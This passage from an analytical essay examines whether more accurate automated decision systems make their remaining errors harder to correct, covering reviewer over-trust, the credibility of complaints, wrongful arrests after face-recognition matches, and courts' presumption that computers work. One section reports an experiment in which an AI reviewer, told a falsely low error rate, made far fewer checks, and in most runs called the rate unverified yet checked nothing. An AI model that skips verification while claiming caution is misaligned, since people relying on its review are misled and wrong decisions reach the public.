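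The prediction of a level total relies on the simplifying assumptions that each case contains at most one important error, that repairs always work, that the reviewer never mistakes a correct decision for a wrong one, and that he decides in advance how long to check. If he instead stops as soon as he finds an error, 0.60% of cases stay wrong when the system's error rate is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10%, and 0.84% when it is 2%. Uncorrected errors then become slightly more common as the system improves, which is a mild form of the stronger claim. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters, which rests on different assumptions, also produced a temporary rise. Lijo has not tested the prediction of a level total, so the weaker claim is the safer conclusion to draw from the model.

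The break-even rate also depends heavily on what c includes. If an office counts the hour its staff need to reverse a decision but not the claimant's unpaid rent, c is 60 and the break-even rate is 10%. The office would then see no reason to check a system that gets one decision in eleven wrong. The harder an error is to undo later, the larger c should be, so an agency with a poor appeals process has more reason to check decisions before acting on them.

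### When reviewers overrate the system

The reviewer in this example knows the true error rate. Suppose instead that he thinks it is a tenth of that. If the true rate is 10%, he checks for less than a minute instead of twelve, and 8.5% of decisions stay wrong instead of 0.85%. Lijo calculates that this over-trust saves the reviewer about 12 minutes per case but leads to a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Underrating the system by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model of a worker choosing how hard to check, and Lijo notes that optimistic beliefs lower quality there too.

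Over-trust can leave more errors uncorrected even as a system becomes more accurate. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 5% but staff believe it is now 0.5%, they stop checking. Uncorrected errors then rise from 0.85% of decisions to 5%.

A headline accuracy figure can mislead reviewers. A caseworker might take "99% accurate" to mean that 99% of a detector's flags are right when only half are. With Lijo's numbers, he would then check each flag for less than a minute and catch 15% of the wrong ones.

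Lijo tested an AI reviewer, a version of Anthropic's Claude, for over-trust. It checked short briefs that another AI had drafted, each containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. Under the reviewer's instructions, each lookup in the filings counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so wrong figures got through only because it made fewer lookups. In another version, Lijo warned the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified, and in 26 of 40 reviews it described the rate as unverified but then checked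 nothing.

Given accurate error rates, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, which is not quite what the model predicts. It switched at about the point where the costs in its instructions made a full check worthwhile. The experiment tested only one AI model, which was told the costs, so it provides no direct evidence about people. It is more relevant to agencies that use one AI to check another, since a reassuring note about the first system's record could lead the second to stop checking.

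### Where checking is cheap

An accurate system's errors need not be hard to correct if checking is very quick. If the reviewer in Lijo's example could find an error in 30 seconds on average instead of five minutes, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.085%. With a system that is wrong 0.8% of the time, he would then spend about a minute on each case and catch 89% of the errors instead of none. Better accuracy alone would mostly have saved him time, but faster checking would also leave fewer people with a wrong decision.

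Machine-checked proofs largely avoid this problem. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. It tests the thousandth proof as thoroughly as the first, even if every proof in between was sound, so an invalid step is no more likely to get through when the mathematician or AI that wrote the proof rarely makes one. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what it is meant to say, and their attention can still lapse.

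Some errors in a document are harder to find than others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check an invented citation or a misquoted source in an AI-drafted document against the record. But if the draft leaves out a court decision that should have settled the case, nothing in the text reveals the omission, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Better accuracy could therefore weaken the search for omissions without weakening the check on citations.

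A disputed debt can take a long time to check. To find out whether a claimant was overpaid six years ago, a caseworker may need her old payslips, her employer's records and the rules that applied at the time. If checking a debt takes an hour on average and undoing a wrong one takes ten, the break-even error rate is about 10%. Undoing a wrong debt may well take much longer, but even at 100 hours the break-even rate would be 1%, and checking a system that is wrong less often than that would take more time than it saved.

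A quick check also has to be independent of the data behind the debt. If the claimant's record contains payslips from someone else with the same name, comparing the debt with that record takes seconds, but the wrong debt will look correct every time.

Identity matches raise a further problem because looking longer may not help. Someone comparing photographs of two similar strangers may be no surer after ten minutes than after one, whereas Lijo's reviewer finds any error if he searches long enough. Rarity may make mistaken matches even harder to detect, though perhaps not in every office. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and colleagues in which people matching unfamiliar faces showed the low-prevalence effect only when they received feedback. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the photographs. An employer's record showing that the person was at work in another city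 that day might settle the question in a few minutes.

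## Why a complaint counts for less against a reliable system

When reviewers miss an error, the person it harmed can still complain. Whether the complaint succeeds depends partly on whether an official believes it, and a more accurate system gives the official more reason to doubt the complaint. The credibility gap is the difference between how readily people believe a system's output and how readily they believe the person disputing it.

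The argument that accuracy widens this gap starts from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability in light of new evidence. Let e be the error rate, a the share of wronged people who complain, and b the share of everyone else who complain, perhaps because they misread the rules or hope to get away with something. The chance that a complaint is justified is then

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

The top line counts wronged people who complain, and the bottom line counts everyone who complains. The table assumes that 30% of wronged people and 3% of the others complain.

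| Error rate | Justified complaints per million decisions | All complaints per million decisions | Chance that a complaint is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,000 | 43,500 | 34% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 32,700 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 30,270 | 1% |

From the top row to the bottom, justified complaints fall by 98% but total complaints fall by only 30%, so almost everyone who complains in the bottom row is mistaken or lying.

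A complaint is equally informative whatever the system's error rate, and in this example it multiplies the odds of an error by ten (a divided by b). But those odds start much lower when the system is reliable, so a complaint raises the chance of an error only from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred.

This arithmetic alone does not justify an official in dismissing her complaint. Complaint rates must also stay the same as the system improves, and the error rate he uses must apply to her case. Her complaint must contain nothing that distinguishes it from the others, and a 1% chance must be too small to be worth investigating.

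### Who complains

Complaint rates could change if people trust a better system more. Wronged claimants may blame themselves or see no point in complaining, and correctly treated claimants may accept the result more easily. If both groups complained half as often, each complaint would be as credible as before, but complaints would reveal half as many errors. To keep a complaint's credibility at 34% when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the share of correctly treated people who complain would have to fall from one in 33 to about one in 1,750.

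Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people contest a machine's decision less than a person's. In six experiments reported in *For me or against me?*, Chao and Choi (2026) asked more than 2,500 people to imagine a workplace dispute, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, in which either a manager or an AI system decided for or against them. Participants considered a favorable decision fair from either, but they considered an unfavorable one fairer from the AI and were less inclined to appeal it, apparently because they thought of AI as unemotional and impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that algorithms often replicate human biases. Most of this evidence concerns attitudes, since the paper lists only one study of behavior.

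*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 5,000 Americans, found roughly the opposite. In a scenario involving a questionable decision about unemployment benefits, about 70% of respondents called the decision unfair when an algorithm made it, compared with about 42% when a person did. Of those who called it unfair, 87% said they would be likely to complain or appeal against the algorithm, and 80% against the person. In a hiring scenario, where the mistake was less obvious, the figures were 49% and 46%, too close to tell apart.

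The results may differ because people suspected the human decision-makers of different things. Someone who loses a promotion may blame office politics, which seems less likely to influence an AI. Respondents in the American survey were more worried about errors and secrecy, and they thought the algorithm was worse on both. Worries about errors should fade as a system's reputation improves, so people may well appeal less against better systems, but neither study tested this by varying the system's accuracy.

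Whether people actually complain can also depend on who appears to have made the decision. In *Gender Biased Resistance to Harsh Feedback*, Saygin, Pollard and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned male- or female-sounding names to evaluators in large economics courses. Students were significantly more likely to contest similar feedback when the evaluator's name sounded female.

### Which error rate applies

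An official can get the arithmetic right and still use the wrong error rate. For example, a 99% accurate fraud detector can be wrong about half the claims it flags when fraud is rare. Suppose again that 30% of wrongly flagged people complain and 3% of rightly flagged people do. Then 91% of complaints about flags are justified. An official who used the overall error rate of 1%, instead of the 50% error rate among flagged claims, would calculate that only 9% are.

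Even an accurate average error rate can mislead an official about an unusual case. Developers have the most reason to fix common failures first, so a mature system's remaining errors are likely to involve circumstances that were rare in its training or testing. Suppose that 1% of claimants have such circumstances, and that the system gets 5% of their decisions wrong but only 0.05% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, yet half of its errors affect that 1% of claimants. A complaint from one of them has a 34% chance of being justified, compared with about 0.5% for a complaint from anyone else. An official who relied on the average would put both at 1%.

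The figures are invented, and real systems will differ in how strongly their errors cluster. An agency also can't measure the error rate for unusual cases unless it knows what makes a case unusual. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Testers would have had to think of the moon as a special case before they could measure how often the software misread it.

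The recorded error rate may also be too low. If an agency counts every decision as correct unless someone successfully disputes it, it misses the errors nobody reports. With a true error rate of 5% and 30% of wronged people complaining, it would record an error rate of 1.5% even if it upheld every justified complaint. Officials who trusted that figure would think 13% of complaints were justified, when the real share is 34%. If they then rejected more complaints, the recorded rate would fall further and the next complainant would find it even harder to succeed.

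### What a complainant can show

So far a complaint has been a bare denial, but a good complaint comes with evidence. The woman whose file contains a stranger's payslips might have tax records showing that she never worked for that employer. Suppose 60% of complainants with a real grievance can produce evidence this strong, and only 0.3% of the others can. The evidence then multiplies the odds that she is right by 200. Her chance of being right rises from 1% to 67% if the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, and from 9% to 95% if it is wrong 1% of the time. Good evidence can therefore outweigh a system's high accuracy, but she needs more of it as the system becomes more accurate.

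Getting the evidence may be the hardest part of contesting a decision. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) point out that people need solid arguments to contest a decision meaningfully, and can't form them without an explanation of the process behind it. The agency has most of the relevant records, and according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that someone could use against them.

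An official who thinks a complainant is probably wrong may still have good reason to investigate. Lijo's model of a rational reviewer also applies to complaints. Under the costs in its example, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.85%. The table applies those costs to the complaints described above and assumes that nobody finds errors in any other way.

| Error rate | Minutes of checking per complaint | Justified complaints upheld | Share of all errors corrected |
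|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5 | 98% | 29% |
| 1% | 11.9 | 91% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 14% | 4% |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% barely hurts a complainant, because a 9% chance that she is right still justifies a twelve-minute search. Cutting it to 0.1% leaves her with less than a minute of the official's time. The weaker claim therefore holds, though most of the effect comes from the second improvement. The stronger claim fails, because uncorrected errors per million decisions fall from about 35,400 to 7,300 and then to 960.

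If an office counted only its own staff time and had a break-even rate of 10%, it would ignore every complaint against a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

A complainant can improve her chances by showing the official where to look. If she identifies the payslip that contains the error, and this cuts his average time to find the error from five minutes to 30 seconds, he should spend just over a minute on each complaint against the best system in the table. He would then uphold 91% of justified complaints instead of 14%.

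### How people weigh a machine's word

Real officials may depart from Bayes' rule in either direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts defer to a machine even when they can easily see that it is wrong. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. They told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI had.

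When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased their distance from the fair mark by 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference, though that estimate is imprecise. Students complain about harsh marks, so the teachers deferred more to the AI in the cases where a student would need them to correct it.

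Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That explanation is shaky, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions and gave their ratings only after they had chosen a mark. The experiment is good evidence that some experts resist a machine's harsh verdict less than a colleague's, but because it varied only the label, it doesn't show that a better record makes them resist it even less.

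In their comments, some teachers worried about unusual cases. One asked whether an AI could take account of a student's absence through illness. Of the comments that expressed reservations, three in four concerned moral blind spots of this kind, and one in four concerned technical limits. These comments are opinions about AI grading and don't measure where its errors fall.

An algorithm can also make people more willing to accuse someone of lying. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that was better than people at spotting lies. Without it, participants were reluctant to accuse others. When they could consult it, only a minority did, but those who did consistently relied on it when making accusations. A caseworker receives a fraud flag without asking for it, so reluctance to consult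 an algorithm may protect claimants less than it protected people in the experiment.

Other research finds that people lose trust in an algorithm after they see it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported this in a 2015 paper, *Algorithm aversion: People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err*. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier studies finding that people excuse equivalent human mistakes more readily and that experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people are. Professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

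Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, may protect people less from highly accurate systems than from poor ones. One proven error could discredit the whole system and so help complainants, but officials have to see the error first, and they seldom see a highly accurate system make one.

People also seem to respond less to accuracy than Bayes' rule requires. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% when told it was 60% accurate. The stated error rate was eight times as high in the second case, but agreement was only six points lower. Feedback on the model's real performance had a somewhat larger effect. Agreement settled at about 75% when the model was right 55% of the time, and at 85% to 90% when it was always right. If officials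 respond this weakly to accuracy, a better record will reduce a complainant's credibility less than the formula implies, but officials will also be too slow to believe complaints against a bad system.

Warnings may help people notice AI errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who were told about possible errors said they noticed mistakes in the AI's results, compared with 82% of those who were not.

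### Whether disbelief is unjust

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases in which a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) applies the idea to American software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. In 2020, a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still in a precarious condition, because of her high risk scores, and pharmacies refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so didn't help her.

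Pozzi argues that doctors treat such a score as a sign of whether to believe the patient at all. The company that owns the software does not reveal how the software weighs the data, so patients and doctors can hardly question the result. Pozzi cites a study in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. A patient whose X-ray shows a broken bone can therefore get a prescription despite a bad score, but a patient with chronic pain may have no evidence beyond her own account.

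Gillett objected that doctors unjustly disbelieve patients even when no software is involved. Pozzi agreed, but replied that a score spreads the same mistake much more widely and leaves doctors with little independent evidence for overruling the score. Nguyen argued that the core problem is automation bias. Pozzi answered that legal pressure would make it extremely hard for even a skeptical doctor to go against the score.

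An official who correctly estimates that 1% of complaints are justified can doubt the next one without being prejudiced. Neither exchange deals with this kind of disbelief, which the statistics support. Pozzi accepts that a doctor with valid reasons to distrust a patient does her no injustice by disregarding her account, and a system's excellent record looks like a valid reason. But Pozzi also rejects drawing a conclusion about one person from a pattern in a population without considering her particular situation.

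Philosophers of law discuss a similar puzzle about convicting people from statistics alone. Suppose a thousand people watch a show for which the organizers sold only ten tickets, and nobody can tell who bought them. Each spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure alone. A common explanation is that the evidence against a spectator would be the same if he had bought a ticket. Others reply that all evidence is fallible, and that a court will convict more innocent people if it rejects a 99% probability but accepts a less reliable eyewitness.

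A system's record resembles the ticket count, because it would look just as good if this claimant's decision were one of the few wrong ones. A fraud flag is better evidence, since a good detector uses her own file and probably wouldn't have flagged her if she were honest. But if her file contains a stranger's payslips, the detector would have flagged her whether or not she was honest. An official can't know whether the payslips are hers until he looks at them, so the system's record may justify doubting her complaint but not refusing to check it. Police make the same mistake when they ignore an alibi because a face-recognition system found a match, and a court can turn the mistake into a rule by presuming that the computer worked.

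## Cases in which the system was nearly always right

The most direct test of the argument is a case in which a tool deserves its reputation for accuracy, the person it identifies has good evidence that it is wrong, and officials believe the tool anyway. Only errors that someone has exposed become known, so these cases can show how hard those errors were to correct, but not what share of all errors is corrected.

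### DNA, fingerprints and cash machines

In 1999, British police arrested Raymond Easton, of Swindon, for a burglary in Bolton, more than 150 miles away. His profile in the national DNA database matched a sample from the scene at six points, and forensic scientists put the odds of a chance match with an unrelated person at one in 37 million. Police charged him even though he had advanced Parkinson's disease, couldn't drive and could barely dress himself. His solicitor pressed for a fuller test, which compared ten points and ruled him out.

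The one-in-37-million figure may well have been correct. But the database held roughly 700,000 profiles, so if a burglar was not in it, a search for his DNA had about a one in 50 chance of matching somebody else. A few hundred such searches would probably produce several false matches. Easton's case also gives some support to the view that accuracy is the best protection, because a more accurate test cleared him.

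The FBI was even more certain about Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, it searched its database for a match to a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. The computer returned 20 candidates, and three FBI examiners concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The FBI called the identification 100% positive. Spanish police disagreed in April. No record showed Mayfield leaving the United States in years, but agents thought he might have traveled under a false name. They arrested him in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

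The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that searching such a large database had made this coincidence more likely. Examiners who had seen Mayfield's print had also begun to find its features in the blurrier one from Madrid. Mayfield was a Muslim convert who had represented a man convicted in a terrorism case. The inspector general thought this might have made the examiners slower to reconsider, so faith in fingerprints may not fully explain why they persisted.

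John Munden, a police constable in Cambridgeshire, complained to the Halifax Building Society in 1992 about six cash-machine withdrawals, worth £460, that he said he had not made. The Halifax insisted that its system was secure, and magistrates convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. He had little evidence besides his word to challenge the bank's records. He won his appeal in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let a defense expert examine its system and the judge refused to admit the bank's computer evidence. The bank's confidence was not based on any published error rate, so the case is better evidence about the effect of a reputation for accuracy than about the effect of accuracy itself. The same is true of the later prosecutions of British sub-postmasters over the Horizon accounting system.

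### How accurate face recognition is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition programs that developers submit. In 2014, the best program failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches. By 2018, the best program failed in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, and the leading programs have improved further since. These tests mostly used clear, front-facing photographs such as police mugshots, and the person sought was in the database.

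Those percentages measure missed matches, but a false match is the greater danger to an innocent person. In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 programs on about 18 million photographs. In comparisons of two photographs, many programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. They also made more false matches for women than for men. In database searches, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. Some of the most accurate programs showed no measurable difference between groups in these searches, so better software can narrow the gap. But when a program does show a difference, a Black woman who disputes its match has a stronger case than the program's average error rate suggests.

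Police can also use the technology with very few false alerts. London's Metropolitan Police points cameras at passers-by and compares their faces with watchlists of people it is looking for, which contain thousands of faces rather than tens of millions. In the year to September 2025, it reported scanning more than three million faces and receiving about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, so about 99.5% of the alerts were right. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force said none of the false alerts led to an arrest. An officer who stops someone on the street can often establish who they are within minutes.

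### Why a large database matters

A passport gate compares a traveler's face with one photograph. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, someone using a stranger's passport has a one in a million chance of getting through. A detective searching for an unknown suspect compares one face with everybody in a database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. On average,

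false matches = false-match rate × faces in the database

| Faces in the database | False matches at one per million | False matches at one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | 0.4 |

The last row gives the 2022 size of a database that Florida police forces share. The figure comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing in which the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sets out one man's case against the police. Some people appear in that database more than once, and lookalikes and relatives make false matches less random in practice than the formula assumes.

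Suppose the culprit is in a database of ten million faces half the time, and the software always finds him when he is. If the software wrongly matches one face in a million, about 5% of its matches are right, and a detective who sees ten or eleven names knows he has to investigate. If it wrongly matches one in 100 million, about 83% are right, and he usually sees one name or none. The better software wrongly matches far fewer people, but a detective who has come to trust single names may stop checking them, even though about one in 11 is still wrong.

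Many facial recognition systems return a ranked list of the closest faces, with a score for each. The ACLU points out that such a score measures how similar two images are, so a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that they show the same person. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

A large database also makes a false match more convincing, because the software picks the faces most like the culprit's from millions. Police may then show a witness the matched person's photograph alongside several others. According to the ACLU, they choose the others to resemble the matched person, not the culprit, so the matched person is likely to look the most like the culprit. A witness who chooses that person repeats the software's mistake but appears to confirm the match independently. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false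 matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from such a set of photographs.

Having a person compare the faces again is a weak check, even when that person is an expert. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners in simulated face recognition tasks. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) notes that software already matches faces more accurately than people in many circumstances, which makes it unclear what a human veto adds.

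### Angela Lipps

In spring 2025, a woman with fake identity cards defrauded banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran the face on one of the cards through facial recognition software, which returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) takes this account from her lawsuit against the city and a Fargo detective. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Her complaint also alleges that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the banks' surveillance video.

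The search used software from Clearview AI, which requires police to treat matches only as possible leads. According to Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that Fargo police presented the match as a positive identification. Searching for the face on a forged card can also produce the wrong suspect even when the software correctly identifies the person in the photograph, because a fraudster can put someone else's picture on the card.

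News reports put Lipps's time in jail at between "more than 5 months" and six months. According to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), she was arrested on July 14, moved to a North Dakota jail on October 30 and released on December 23, 162 days after her arrest. Her complaint gives December 24 as the release date. The 108 days she has mentioned cover only her time in Tennessee.

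The match may not account for all of that time. ABC News reports that, according to the complaint, Tennessee authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the long wait to her attempt to contest extradition.

She was freed soon after somebody looked at the evidence. Gall (2026) reports that her lawyer found bank records of purchases in Tennessee at the times of the North Dakota frauds. On December 12 he told prosecutors that he had evidence that might clear her. A detective interviewed her on December 19, and she was free a few days later. It was her first police interview, 158 days after her arrest. The police chief said that his department had not known she was in custody until December 5. For most of her time in jail, then, nobody had asked for her account, so nobody had weighed it against the software's result.

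Even her release did not fully correct the error. She had already lost her home and car, and police and prosecutors decided only that it was "not definitive" whether she had taken part. One of her lawyers says in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) that the authorities have never formally stated that she was not involved.

### The Jacksonville arrests

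In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was accused of the crime. He had a chance to deny it, but the officer didn't believe him. This account comes from the ACLU's filing on Dillon's behalf, and no court has yet tested it.

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search on images of the suspect and reported that Dillon was a "93% match". The images were apparently photographs of a computer screen playing surveillance footage, with the man's face turned away and partly in shadow. That afternoon, the investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man in the images. Dillon then called two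 police departments about the accusation, and both told him the officer's call sounded like a hoax or a scam.

The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, which was unlikely for a man living 300 miles away. License plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. But when an officer showed the manager six photographs, she picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. The arrest warrant application included the 93% score and her choice, but left out his denial, the plate search, the distance and her description of the suspect as a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant, and police arrested Dillon in August 2024, eight months after the phone call. He spent a night in jail and months under prosecution before the state dropped the charges.

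*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) also describes a second man, referred to as Nick, whom deputies handcuffed in front of customers at the Jacksonville supermarket where he worked. They dismissed his denials and charged him with using the internet to entice a 13-year-old girl. A court order separated him from his young daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been removed stayed on file. It could count against him in a later check, even though a court has accepted that the accusation was wrong.

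In the third case, a seller with a fake Georgia identity card sold a man a stolen car for $30,000 in a Jacksonville parking lot. A face recognition search led police to Jalil Richardson, a father of ten in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to Atlanta Black Star, he spent a month in jail there and another 50 days in Jacksonville while his lawyer tried to prove that police had the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that he lost his home and job.

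The ACLU also mentions Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015. The software had assigned the match low confidence, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history, identifying him as the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false, and the ACLU says he could not obtain enough information about the system to challenge it. Unlike Lipps, he had no bank record to settle whether the match was wrong, so that remains in dispute.

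### What the police say

Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, defended the case against Lipps in March 2026. In comments that Coen quotes, he pointed out that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation before charging her, and that a judge had found probable cause and authorized her extradition. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that he also conceded that month that his officers had overlooked steps, which he called "a big training issue". Gadget Review's *Are AI Arrests Becoming An Epidemic?* reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls face recognition "one tool among many" and points to the photo lineups and witnesses that supported its cases.

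These defenses would be stronger if the later checks had been independent of the match. A judge who reads a warrant application normally sees the evidence the detective chose to include. According to the ACLU, the prosecutor and the judge in Dillon's case could not weigh his denial because the officer never recorded it.

Written rules did not prevent the arrests either. Jacksonville Beach's policy described matches as "strictly investigative leads", but did not specify what an officer had to do to confirm one. Detroit has gone further and prohibits arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup. Its settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested in 2020, also requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which the department used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

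A federal judge in Kentucky has treated confirming a face recognition match as a constitutional matter. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, and Detective Ryan Kilmer searched for his face with an image from the bank's camera. The software returned two different men, according to an online newsletter, *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026). At least one result had to be wrong. Kilmer chose Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and prosecutors dropped the charges only after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

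On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no trial has tested Osorio's allegations. But the principle as reported makes no exception for very accurate software, so a detective with a much better program would still need other evidence.

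### Accuracy or poor police work

The ACLU would reject the idea that any of these people were victims of an accurate system. Its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* argues that the technology "frequently gets it wrong". That may be true of Dillon's search. It used a photograph of a screen showing a shadowed face, while NIST's best-known results come from clear portraits, so those results give little reason to trust the match. His case is good evidence that an impressive number can outweigh a denial, but weaker evidence that real accuracy has that effect. Easton's and Mayfield's cases are better tests of the effect of real accuracy, because DNA profiling and fingerprint comparison are usually right.

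Poor investigation clearly contributed. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told A&E that police in the Lipps case had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA, and could also have checked Lipps's alibi or sought her phone's location history. He thinks they would have done more to confirm an anonymous tip. If he is right, the software's reputation may have caused the poor investigation, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. But careless detectives might have arrested the same people on any plausible lead.

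Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about seven in ten of the first 375 American convictions that DNA testing overturned, according to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Those prisoners had served 14 years on average, far longer than anyone in the face recognition cases. The comparison is uneven because the prisoners had all been convicted, while most of the people arrested after a false match had their charges dropped. Still, police, prosecutors and juries can disbelieve an innocent person without an accurate machine, and in the DNA cases a very accurate test eventually freed the prisoners.

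A fairer comparison would follow innocent suspects from the first lead onward. If police took as long to check an alibi after a mistaken eyewitness as after a false match, the software would have changed the source of the error but not how hard it was to correct. If they took longer after a false match, the software would look responsible for the delay. Researchers could test this by giving detectives case files that were identical except for whether the lead came from a witness, an anonymous caller or a face match. They would then count how many detectives asked for the bank records. To isolate the effect of accuracy, they would also have to vary the software's stated error rate.

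We can't answer the question from the 15 known arrests. They accumulated while face recognition was improving, but police were also using it more, and nobody knows how many searches they ran in that time. The list also leaves out anyone wrongly arrested who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, or who had no purchase record to show where they were on the day of the crime.

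## Courts that presume computers work

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales presume a computer was working unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't. This presumption of reliability is a legal rule, whereas a detective who trusts a face match is using his own judgment, and a more careful colleague might have checked the alibi first.

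In theory, the presumption that computers work changes little. The prosecution must still prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and once a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to show that the computer worked. But that evidence is usually in error logs, support records and source code, which belong to the other side. A shop manager accused of stealing from the till can swear that she took nothing, but her word is not evidence about the software. She has to ask for the logs, which she may not know exist. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister who opposed simply abolishing the presumption, accepted in February 2026 that it can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants" (*Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026, a record of House of Lords proceedings republished by Parallel Parliament).

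Courts don't require evidence that a computer has been reliable before presuming that it works. They apply the presumption equally to software that experts have tested for years and to software that nobody has tested. An official who doubts a complaint because the system has a good record at least has some evidence for that doubt.

### From proof to presumption

The law used to put the burden on the party relying on computer evidence. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required that party to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had been working properly or that any faults had not affected its output.

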